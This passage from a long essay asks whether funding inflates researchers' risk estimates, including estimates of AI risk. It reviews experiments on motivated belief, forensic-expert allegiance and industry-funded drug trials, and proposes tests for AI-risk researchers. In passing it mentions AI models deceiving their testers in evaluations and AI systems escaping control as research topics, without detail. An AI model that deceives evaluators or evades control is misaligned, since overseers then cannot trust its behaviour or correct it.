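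Thaler's design avoids Little's problem because an honest person can match a motivated person's beliefs only by starting from different priors. Thaler asked participants for the part of the prior that matters and fixed the rest by choosing the source at random.

One question was about crime under President Obama. The rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million Americans in 2008, and subjects had to guess the rate in 2016, which was 53. Republicans presumably wanted the answer to be higher and Democrats lower. Eight other questions covered political topics such as guns, refugees and racial discrimination. Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed the attention checks, and 897 of those preferred one party to the other. Everyone got $3, and more accurate answers gave them a better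 chance of winning another $10.

On average, subjects thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party (standard error 0.6 points). The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. Subjects trusted messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, less than messages that suited their party but more than those that didn't. A replication a year later, with preregistered hypotheses, gave the same results.

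Subjects also trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones on the political topics. This follows from the design, because when someone's guess is too high, the Fake News message is that the answer is even higher, and people who guess too high often want the answer to be high.

Some subjects may have misunderstood what a median is, but the gap was about the same for the third or so whose guess was exactly midway between their upper and lower bounds. Others may have been cheering for their party instead of stating a belief. But then they should have slanted their first guess too, and would have had no reason to slant it further after the message. Thaler's subjects did slant it further. It is harder to rule out that people guessed hastily at first, then thought again on the next page and moved toward what they believed. Thaler found no sign that people thought longer about welcome messages,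 on which they spent 14.6 seconds, compared with 14.8 on unwelcome ones.

Thaler's subjects gave welcome messages an average trust of about 62% and unwelcome ones about 53%, as if wanting an answer to be true had multiplied its odds by 1.2. Even a bias this small would multiply the odds by about six if it affected ten separate pieces of news, raising an estimate from 5% to 25%. The experiment can't show whether the bias builds up this way, because subjects saw only one message per question, and Thaler expects precise evidence to limit it.

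The method works for any question with a numerical answer, so someone could use it on people who study catastrophes. The experimenter has to know the answer, which rules out asking for p(doom). But many checkable facts make a danger look larger or smaller, such as how many laboratory-acquired infections a country recorded last year, or how often a new AI model deceived its testers in some evaluation. Each researcher would give a median, then see a message saying that things were worse, or better, than they had guessed. A researcher with a motive to see danger would trust "worse" messages more than "better" ones. Staff at AI companies might trust "better" messages more, and people with similar training in unrelated fields would give a baseline.

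A hundred researchers answering nine questions each would probably be enough. If their answers varied as much as those of Thaler's subjects, the standard error would be about 1.8 points. A gap of 9 points would be unmistakable, but a gap of 3 could easily be chance.

A gap would still not show that money caused it. Thaler's subjects received no salaries from their parties. A risk researcher may want a danger to be large because of friendships, reputation, or ten years already spent studying it. To isolate the effect of money, someone would have to test the same people before and after they received funding.

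### Estimates that drift

A person's past estimates can also be informative, because honest estimates have no predictable drift. Suppose a researcher puts a risk at 5% and is waiting for the result of an experiment. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the result will be alarming, which would raise her estimate to 17%, and an 80% chance that it will be reassuring, which would lower it to 2%. Her expected estimate after the experiment is

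0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%,

the same as her estimate now. This is true of any honest updater. If she expected to be at 8% next month, she would already have reason to believe 8%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Writing π for the estimate and t for the time,

E[π at t + 1, given everything known at t] = π at t.

Suppose a student who puts the risk at 5% is about to take a job in a field where most newcomers end up at 20%. She should raise her estimate before she starts if she thinks they got there by learning something true, and try not to follow them if she thinks they were fitting in. It makes no sense for her to stay at 5% while expecting the job to change her mind.

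Now suppose the researcher's estimate climbs from 5% to 25% over three years. Let q be the chance, judged from where she started, that she would ever get that high. Those cases contribute at least q × 25% to her expected estimate, which must equal 5%, so q can't exceed one in five. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the extreme case, in which an honest updater moves from 5% to 100% at most 5% of the time.

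A single climb from 5% to 25% is weak evidence of bias, because an honest estimate that starts at 5% can have up to a one in five chance of reaching 25%. If the danger is real, an honest person's estimate of it may rise for years. Many climbs would be stronger evidence. If the researcher had followed ten unrelated dangers, each starting at 5%, and six of them had reached 25%, honest updating would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

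A hundred colleagues who all climbed from 5% to 25% are a different matter. If each had reached 25% independently, the chance of it happening honestly would be one in five multiplied by itself a hundred times. But people in one field read the same papers and see the same new AI systems released. If one piece of news would raise all their estimates together, then the chance that all hundred climb is still one in five, and the hundred paths count as one. If their changes are partly correlated, with a correlation of ρ, the average change of n people carries about as much information as

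n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the hundred colleagues are worth two. Even with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth only nine. This limits what anyone can infer from the real series of AI-risk estimates, since most of the news behind them reached the whole field at once.

Augenblick and Rabin turned the martingale property into a more sensitive test. They measure how much someone's estimates move by adding up the squared changes,

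movement = Σ (new estimate − old estimate)²,

and they measure uncertainty by π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. For an honest updater, the average movement equals the average uncertainty reduction over any period. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to an answer.

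Suppose the researcher's risk estimate will either rise from 5% to 25% or fall to zero. If she is honest, the chance that it rises is one in five.

| Path | Chance | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 1 in 5 | 0.0400 | −0.1400 | 0.1800 |
| 5% to 0% | 4 in 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | −0.0450 |
| Average | | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |

The climb on its own has far too much movement, because she changed her mind and became less certain. The many drops to zero offset that excess. If most of her estimates on unrelated questions climbed, the average difference would be well above zero.

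The equality holds between any two dates, so nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to apply the test. It also holds if the researcher reports only once a year or misses some of the news. The test does require many estimates that don't all depend on the same events.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They grouped the data by event as well as by person when calculating the margin of error, because forecasters share news. The estimates moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess movement.

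These volunteer forecasters got the same pay whatever they predicted, so excess movement doesn't show that money has biased anyone. Overreacting to news causes it, as does forgetting earlier information. If AI-risk researchers showed 20% excess movement, that would be no more than these forecasters showed.

The test is also poor at detecting the bias that matters most here. It detects estimates that drift toward 50%, but if a field's estimates crept from 30% to 70%, one point at a time, they would show a movement of 0.004 and no uncertainty reduction, so they would look almost perfectly honest. The test also misses estimates that were inflated from the start. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people began at 60% when they should have begun at 50%, and then updated correctly. With 100 paths, the movement test detected the error 6% of the time, about as often as it would raise a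 false alarm. A simpler test of whether the average change is zero detected it 52% of the time.

Augenblick and Rabin see this as a possible advantage because they wanted to detect bad reasoning, not bad starting points. For funded causes, the starting points matter too. The simpler test is better for checking them, and the critics have already said which way they expect the bias to go. But it works only if the estimates can eventually be compared with outcomes, so it would have to use smaller questions that resolve within a few years. If a field's estimates started too high, they should fall on average as those questions resolve.

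### Before and after a grant

The most direct test of whether money raises risk estimates is to ask every applicant to a fund for their estimate before the decision and again afterwards, using the same definition of the risk and the same time period. A grant changes a researcher's income but gives them very little information about the danger. If money raises estimates, the winners' estimates should rise compared with those of the applicants who lost.

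The comparison should be between applicants who narrowly won funding and those who narrowly missed it. Winners as a whole may differ from losers in many ways. For instance, a panel that likes alarming proposals will fund people whose estimates were already high and perhaps already rising. Applicants just above and below the funding line probably differ very little, and a small change in the panel's mood could have reversed the decisions. A funder could improve the comparison further by choosing among the borderline applications by lottery.

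How many people would this take? Suppose the applicants' odds are as spread out as in the earlier example of people who had thought honestly about a catastrophe, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale in powers of ten, the standard deviation σ is 1. Doubling the odds is a shift δ of 0.301. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is

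n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 174.

Asking for estimates before the decision as well as after it reduces the number of people needed, because most of the spread comes from disagreements that already existed. If earlier and later estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which brings it to about 63 people per group. That isn't an enormous study, but it probably means pooling several funding rounds or several funders.

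Detecting a smaller effect would take many more people. If a grant raised the odds by only 20%, the study would need about 2,500 people in each group, or 900 if it also used their earlier estimates. Finding no effect among 63 people would therefore rule out a large effect from a single grant but would be only weak evidence against a small one.

The timing of the second survey matters too. After a year on a grant, winners may have learned from their reading that the danger is worse than they thought. If their estimates rise within a few weeks of the decision, before the work begins, learning is a poor explanation. The decision is itself some evidence, since it shows that a panel found the proposal convincing, but for proposals near the funding cutoff it is only slight evidence about the danger.

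Rejected applicants may also lower their estimates, since deciding that the danger was never so large would make the rejection easier to bear. The gap between the groups would then show that money influences estimates, but not that the winners had inflated theirs. Comparing each group's estimates with its earlier ones would at least show which group had changed.

The people who ask the questions should not work for the funder. As Druckman and McGrath point out, people don't always say what they believe, and an applicant who hopes for another grant has good reason to give the funder a high risk estimate. A confidential survey by outsiders would reduce that problem. The survey could also include Thaler's questions before and after the grant decision. If applicants who won grants then trusted the message "worse than you guessed" more than they had before, the change would be hard to explain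 by anything they had learned.

Even a good study of this kind would miss some of the bias. One more grant may not change how a researcher with ten years in the field feels about the answer, so first-time applicants who have never earned money from the field would be the most informative. Applicants may also have already raised their estimates while writing the proposal. And because the study compares changes within the same people, it would not detect the effect of a funder hiring people whose estimates were already high.

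### How far to discount a paid warning

Until someone does such studies, people who hear a warning from someone with a financial interest in it still have to decide how much to believe it. Suppose you think a danger is 5% likely to be real, and an expert warns that it is. If honest experts give such warnings 90% of the time when a danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, an honest expert's warning multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19, which raises your estimate to 32%.

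Now suppose the expert's income depends on the danger, and experts in this position also warn 60% of the time when there is no danger. The warning is then only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and your estimate rises to 7%.

Even with that heavy discount, the estimate went up. If the expert would give the warning no matter what, the likelihood ratio is one and the estimate should stay at 5%. Going below 5% would be justified only if experts gave warnings more often when the danger is absent than when it is present, and a salary gives them no reason to do that.

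Usually you won't know whether the money has influenced the expert. If you think there is an even chance that it has, you can combine the two cases by averaging the probabilities of a warning. If the danger is real, the expert gives a warning 90% of the time. If it isn't, the probability of a warning is the average of 10% and 60%, or 35%. The ratio of 90% to 35% is about 2.6, so a warning raises your estimate to 12%.

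Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence than statements that serve it. In the example, the expert whose income depends on the danger fails to warn 10% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it isn't. If this expert says there is nothing to worry about, the odds of danger are divided by four, and your estimate falls from 5% to 1.3%. A warning only multiplied the odds by 1.5. Druckman and McGrath mention a similar effect in politics, where a liberal news outlet that criticises a Democrat may become more credible to conservatives. By the same reasoning, a warning about AI deserves more weight from someone who earns a living by selling it than from someone who earns a living by studying its dangers.

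Several weak warnings can add up. Five independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 5% to 29%. But warnings from five employees of the same organisation, with the same donor and the same reading list, are closer to one independent warning than to five.

Druckman and McGrath note that when research affects policy, people with a stake in that policy have an incentive to portray the scientists as driven by funding if they dislike the findings, and as neutral if they like them. A company that would lose money from regulation will tend to accuse risk researchers of exaggerating whether or not they do, so its accusation also deserves less weight.

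These discounts apply only to the part of a warning that the listener has to take on trust. If the expert supplies data and an argument, and people with no stake in the result check them and find them sound, the listener no longer needs to guess how the expert's salary affected the conclusion.

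## Experiments that assign people a paymaster or a side

In some American states, a court can keep a sex offender locked up after his sentence ends if he still seems too dangerous to release. The state and the defence each hire psychologists to score his risk. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) cite an earlier finding that the state's experts gave much higher scores than the defence's. Lawyers may be picking experts who already lean their way, or experts may shift toward whoever hires them, which would be an allegiance effect. Court records can't show which explanation is right, because nobody assigns the experts to sides at random.

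Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) used deception to randomly assign 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to a side. Their experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, is probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether a paymaster changes a risk estimate. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two standard risk tests to experts who would return later for paid scoring. Three weeks after the training, a lawyer spent 15 minutes telling the experts about a large case. He told a random half of them that he worked for the prosecution, and the other half that he worked for the defence. They then scored three or four offenders for $100 a file. The lawyer's case was invented, everyone scored the same files from old cases, and the money came from a research grant. Only four people guessed the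 truth.

One test was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which has 20 items worth up to two points each. Many items require judgement, such as whether the offender is "glib" or "superficially charming". The other test, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts on file, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions.

The prosecution's experts scored each of the three main offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than the defence's experts did. Psychologists often express such a gap as an effect size d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The largest d in the study was 0.85, so the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts.

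Pacific Standard also reports that if every prosecution expert is paired with every defence expert, as a trial might pair them, the prosecution expert's score is more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Boccaccini said that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. That comparison probably makes the effect look larger than it was, because experts on the same side also disagreed a lot with each other. If the scores followed bell curves, a three-point gap between the sides' averages and a 29% share of such pairs imply a standard deviation of about 3.8 points within each group. With that much disagreement, the prosecution expert's score would be more than six points higher in about 13% of pairs even if nobody were biased. So 15 minutes with the lawyer roughly doubled the share of such pairs, which is still a large effect for so little persuasion.

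Scores on the Static-99R differed less between the two sides. According to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a post on the blog of a group that campaigns to reform sex-offender laws, the gap was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. An expert who wants a higher score can decide that a man's charm is superficial, but the Static-99R uses facts such as his age, which leave less room for judgment. The formula for rewarded beliefs also predicts a smaller gap here, because in it the drift grows with uncertainty.

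Experience didn't protect the experts from bias, and neither their specialty nor their attitude to sex offenders predicted who would show it. When the researchers sent them their scores, the experts agreed that allegiance was a problem but thought it affected other people. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected veterans. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a "blind spot". If risk researchers are like these experts, asking them whether their funding affects their estimates will reveal very little.

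The experiment has two limits that matter for funded causes. First, both groups earned $100 a file whatever score they gave, so the researchers varied the client and the pep talk, not the financial incentive. Some experts may have hoped that a pleased client would hire them again, but nobody promised that. Second, there was no neutral group, so the three-point gap could mean that each side moved by a point and a half or that only one side moved. If the defence's experts lowered their scores at all, the gap overstates how much the other side inflated theirs. Murrie also notes, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that not every expert showed a bias.

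A later experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter found a milder effect. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, they asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated abuse case. They told a random half that the prosecution wanted them and the other half that the defence did. In one version of the interview the police asked badly leading questions, and in the other they mostly didn't. The experts planned testimony that favoured their own side, but only for the better interview, where the evidence was less clear-cut. Which side hired them made no significant difference to how they rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview. The equivalent in a funded cause would be researchers who estimate probabilities honestly but are selective about what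 they report.

### Who takes which job

Murrie's experiment assigned people to sides at random, so it can't show how much selection adds in real cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, measured one part of that selection. The 206 forensic psychologists in the study worked in places with the death penalty. They rated their support for it from 1 to 9 and said whom they would work for in a capital case.

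| Would work for | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, defence or court | 140 | 3.33 |
| Only the defence, or the defence and the court | 18 | 2.04 |
| Only the court | 6 | 3.24 |
| Only the prosecution, or the prosecution and the court | 0 | – |
| None of them | 42 | 2.69 |

The strongest opponents of the death penalty mostly worked for the defence or stayed out of capital cases. Neal points out that the people who remain available for these cases therefore support the death penalty somewhat more than the profession as a whole.

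The effect on the two sides is small, though. If each side hired at random from everyone willing to work for it, the prosecution's experts would average 3.33 in support and the defence's 3.18, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Lawyers don't hire at random, so the real gap is probably larger. Neal also asked about hypothetical choices and measured attitudes instead of risk scores.

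People's views should affect whether they make a career in a funded cause much more than they affected whether these psychologists accepted a case, because a career can last for decades. A psychologist who mildly dislikes the death penalty can still spend a week on a capital case, and two-thirds of Neal's sample would work for anyone.

### Persuading others and oneself

Competitive debaters argue for whichever side they draw, often against their own opinions. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 of them at four international tournaments. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could do no research. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, with cash prizes for accuracy. For example, when the motion was to regret the European Union's freedom of movement, they estimated the probability that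 more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free zone had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

The two groups of debaters held the same beliefs before they learned their sides. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters thought statements that helped their side were 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did (standard error 1.1 points). They were also 6 points more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation.

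Unlike Murrie's study, this one had a neutral group. Some of the tournaments' judges answered the same factual questions, and their answers fell between the two sides' answers, which suggests that each side had moved by about half the gap. A shift of 3.5 points from 50% multiplies the odds by about 1.15, close to the factor of 1.2 in Thaler's experiment on political news. The same change in odds would raise a 5% risk to 5.7%.

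The shift was small but hard to remove. After an hour of hearing the other side, the gap was 5 points on the facts and 8 on confidence. A day later, the gap on the facts was still 80% of what it had been just after the debates. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Debaters with above-average experience had less than half the bias of the others on factual questions, but just as much when predicting who would win. The judges, from the same community, predicted the bias in advance and overestimated it on the facts, so knowing about the bias doesn't seem to have prevented it.

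The bias arose partly because debaters spent their preparation time looking for arguments for their own side and then didn't allow for having looked harder there. The same could easily happen in a funded cause. A researcher who has spent years looking for ways an AI system might escape control will know many more of those than reasons it might not. A volunteer who did the same reading would have the same problem, so this part of the bias comes from the task, not the money.

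*Bribing the Self* (2020), by Gneezy and colleagues, tested the effect of money more directly. People advised a client on which of two assets to buy and earned a commission for recommending one of them. Some learned about the commission before they assessed the assets, and others only afterwards. Those who knew first gave more biased advice, even though everyone had the same information and the same commission at stake when they advised. If the advisers had simply taken the bribe, the timing would have made no difference. Schwardmann and colleagues, who list the study among earlier laboratory work, report that it sampled 900 online workers and found a difference of 34 percentage points in beliefs about which asset the client would prefer. The advisers had no financial reason to state those beliefs accurately.

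The order matters because people seem to find it easier to interpret vague evidence in a convenient way than to revise a judgement they have already made. This is somewhat reassuring about a researcher who reached a high estimate as a student and later took a job in the field, but less so about how they interpret new evidence once they are being paid.

Effects like these are often smaller in later studies. In a well-known mock-trial experiment, bargainers disagreed more about a case if they knew their side before reading the evidence. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019 and found an effect about half the original size. The debaters' average shift, including a weak result on charitable donations, was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect this gap arises because journals prefer large effects and laboratory researchers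 choose especially divisive topics.

### A stake in the price of wheat

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, tested whether people come to believe what pays them even when, unlike debaters and advisers, they have nobody to persuade. 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price, which could be anywhere from £4,000 to £16,000. "Farmers" earned £1 in real money for each £1,000 that the price rose, and "Bakers" earned the same for each £1,000 that it fell. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

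The Farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average (standard error £123), or about 4% of the possible range. The gap was £635 on the charts that students found most uncertain and £269 on the rest, as the formula for rewarded beliefs predicts. Mayraz excluded thirteen students who admitted to shading their answers. Students who thought that nobody can predict prices showed less bias than those who thought prices were predictable, though one might expect the first group to just write down the number they hoped for.

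Bénabou and Tirole hold that people bias their beliefs less when being wrong would lose them more, so a larger accuracy bonus should reduce the bias. One model of this kind implies that raising the bonus from £1 to £5 should cut the gap to a fifth of its size. Instead the gap was £298 with the £1 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus, though the increase may well be due to chance. Together with the finding that a prize ten times larger made no difference to the debaters, this is evidence against that part of their theory.

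Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate Mayraz's main result in 2022 and found that people leaned toward pessimism instead. Engelmann and colleagues also found pessimism about monetary gains in their own 600-person experiment. So there is little good evidence that a person who merely stands to gain from an outcome will think it more likely.

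The evidence is better for people who have a client or an audience. In an earlier laboratory study of 688 people by Schwardmann and van der Weele, telling participants that they could try to persuade others they had scored well on a test raised their own confidence that they had by 6 percentage points. Workers in a funded cause are more like these participants than like Mayraz's Farmers, because they write grant proposals, brief officials and give talks, and an audience that doubts the danger is unlikely to pay for the work. If money does raise their estimates, it may do so mostly because they have to persuade people to get it.

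### Fear in the other direction

People who work on a catastrophe may also be frightened of it. Engelmann and colleagues tested how fear affects beliefs by showing people ambiguous patterns, such as stripes tilted slightly left or right, and paying them to identify which kind they had seen. In each round, one kind of pattern brought a one in three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money a few seconds later, regardless of the participant's answer.

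Across the first four experiments, with 1,114 people, participants correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the dangerous ones. The difference was 4 points with electric shocks and between 4 and 17 points with losses of money, and it was larger when the patterns were harder to read. Increasing the accuracy bonus, by as much as 200 times, had no effect in the first three experiments. In the fourth, where people could take their time and count dots on the screen, the bonus reduced the bias among those who worked harder and became more accurate.

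If dangerous and harmless patterns were equally common, these figures mean that people reported danger about 46% of the time when the right answer was 50%. That multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.85, so fear lowered people's estimates by roughly as much as drawing a side raised the debaters' estimates. The two numbers come from different tasks, so adding them together would not make sense.

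Fear may lower outsiders' estimates too, which would explain part of the gap between them and the specialists. The bias in Engelmann's experiments varied between people but was fairly stable within each person, and some people reliably saw more danger than there was. If such people are more likely to take up work on catastrophes, a field could consist largely of people whose estimates fear lowers least, along with some whose estimates it raises.

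Someone who works on a risk may also fear losing their job if the danger turns out to be small. Extinction is worse than unemployment, but the fear of it may not have more influence. In the one experiment that varied the size of the loss, raising it from 10p to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their bias.

### From an afternoon to a career

Nobody has randomly assigned people to a career. The forensic experts met their client for 15 minutes, and the longest follow-up of the debaters was one day. Years of exposure could strengthen such a shift or weaken it, and the little evidence on this is mixed. In the electric-shock experiment, the bias was more than twice as large in the first half as in the second, though the difference may be due to chance. In one of the experiments on monetary losses, the bias grew over time.

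A forensic expert also knows which answer the client wants, and expects the other side to hire someone to argue the opposite. In a funded cause, the funder's wishes are often less obvious, and there may be no opponent. An expert who expects a rebuttal might exaggerate to offset it. A researcher with no opponent has less reason to do that, but if the researcher does exaggerate, nobody else has the job of pointing it out.

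The bias is probably larger when there is no clear right answer. Scores moved more on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R, the bias in Engelmann's experiments grew as the pattern got harder, and McAuliff and Arter found allegiance only where the evidence had no glaring flaws. Estimating the risk from AI takes far more judgement than any of these tasks. The estimates can also move much further, since PCL-R scores stop at 40 points while honest estimates of an unprecedented risk can differ by a factor of a hundred.

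None of these experiments varied the size of a salary, and higher pay need not mean more bias. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith had students tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On an 11-point scale, students paid $1 for this later rated the task 1.8 points higher than students who were paid nothing, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to tell the lie, whereas students who got $1 had to convince themselves that it was partly true. The study was small and didn't reward honest ratings, so it deserves little weight. Still, it's a reason to doubt the defence that risk workers must be unbiased because they could earn five times as much elsewhere, since people who have given up that much money have a strong reason to want the danger to be real.

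We can very roughly calculate the effect on an actual estimate if we assume that the shift grows in proportion to how much people disagree to begin with. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who had thought honestly about a catastrophe, one standard deviation was a factor of ten in the odds. Half of the debaters' gap, an eighth of a standard deviation, would then multiply the odds by 1.3 and raise an estimate of 5% to about 6.6%. Half of the forensic experts' gap, about 0.4 standard deviations, would multiply the odds by 2.5 and raise 5% to about 12%. In the same example, selection of people multiplied the median odds by 28. An allegiance effect of the size that these researchers measured could therefore double an estimate, but it couldn't turn 5% into 50% unless it built up over the years.

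## Comparisons of studies by who paid for them

Many published studies state who paid for them, so anyone can sort the results by funder, although nobody can run an experiment that assigns researchers to a funder for 20 years. Medicine has the most studies to compare because companies pay for so many trials of their own products. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled 75 papers that had compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence.

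Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of the independent studies of a drug favoured it, about two-thirds of the manufacturer's studies would. Only four papers had compared findings on side effects, too few to tell whether those findings differed by funder.

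Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-funded trials and other trials on most standard quality checks, such as whether the researchers really assigned patients at random and whether they lost track of many of them. The industry-funded trials were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. In an earlier review by Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003), *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, industry-funded studies had about four times the odds of favouring the sponsor, yet none of the 13 papers that examined methods judged them to be of poorer quality.

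Reviewers can use a quality checklist to judge whether a trial answered its question properly, but not why the company chose that question. A company can test only the drugs it expects to succeed, or compare its drug with a weak rival. It can try several analyses and report the best one, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It can also describe a mediocre result in favorable terms. In the six papers that Lundh and colleagues found on this last point, the conclusions of industry-funded studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98).

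*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) examined 370 trials to see whether company-funded trials had more favourable conclusions because their results were better. Researchers recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice in 51% of company-funded trials and 16% of those funded by non-profit organisations. The gap remained after adjustment for the drug's effectiveness and side effects.

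### The same drugs under different funders

Companies might get better results because they fund better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same two treatments but had different funders. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against its competitor Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials that Wyeth didn't fund.

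The results for paroxetine, another antidepressant, show the calculation most clearly. In trials with its manufacturer's involvement, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved, against 31% on a placebo. In the other trials, 25% improved on paroxetine and 23% on the placebo. The drug's advantage was 16 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second, so the calculated effect of sponsorship was 14 points.

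Oostrom made the same comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's average advantage over the weakest treatment in its trial was 49% larger when its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial. Sponsored drugs were also 43% more likely to show a statistically significant benefit.

The effect was 39% where the comparison included trials with no industry sponsor, and 83% where every trial had one. When two companies test their drugs against each other, each has a reason to make its own look better, so the gap between their results reflects both biases. The same would happen if someone compared risk estimates from AI companies with those from charities that warn about AI, and even a large gap would not show how much each side's bias contributed.

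Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from trials going unpublished. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and the design differences Oostrom could observe explained only about 4% of the effect, though with a wide margin of error. But sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the drug had done well. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data. If three trials were missing for every one in the data, and the missing trials resembled the few unpublished ones Oostrom had found, including them would remove about 90% of the effect. Under a milder assumption about what was missing, including the missing trials would remove about half.

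If a company honestly runs four identical trials of a drug and publishes only the best result, that result will on average be about one standard error above the truth by chance alone. Checking the researchers' honesty would not reveal the bias, because each of them reported a trial correctly. A group that studies AI risk could produce the same effect by testing four models for dangerous behaviour and writing a paper only about the one that showed it.

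Wording can matter too. In ProMarket, Oostrom describes two companies that each compared the antidepressants sertraline and venlafaxine. Venlafaxine's manufacturer found its drug significantly more effective. Sertraline's manufacturer found the two equally effective, but concluded that sertraline was preferable because it had milder side effects.

### How large the bias is in newer evidence

Some newer comparisons find a smaller bias. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) took 2,725 trials that earlier reviewers had grouped by treatment and condition, and compared trials within each group. Overall, commercial funding had no statistically significant effect on how well treatments appeared to work.

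The result depended on how the underlying studies defined commercial funding. Those that looked only at whether a trial had commercial money found no exaggeration, but in those that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial, trials at high risk of influence exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average (interval 3% to 21%). If an independent trial found that a drug cut the odds of death by 20%, a high-risk trial would report a cut of about 30%. This suggests that funders bias results less when they only provide money than when they also help plan the study and write it up, though the comparison is between two small groups of studies.

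A larger project by many of the same researchers has combined data on 4,936 trials. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues gave a preliminary estimate of 10% exaggeration (interval 4% to 16%), based on about a fifth of those trials. More than a third of the 4,936 trials didn't report who had funded them.

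These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 27% in the Cochrane review, which counted favourable results instead of measuring the size of the benefit. A small increase in the estimated benefit can change the result of many trials from "no significant effect" to "it works". The Cochrane figure also includes the effect of the companies' choice of drugs and comparators, which the closer matching partly removes.

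Single specialties often have too few trials to show whether industry funding affects results. In hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found positive main results in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The difference was not significant, but the ratio of 1.26 is almost exactly the Cochrane figure. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 influential trials with industry money and found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. The Cochrane review is still the usual reference, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, cites it as the evidence on industry funding.

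### Studies of harm

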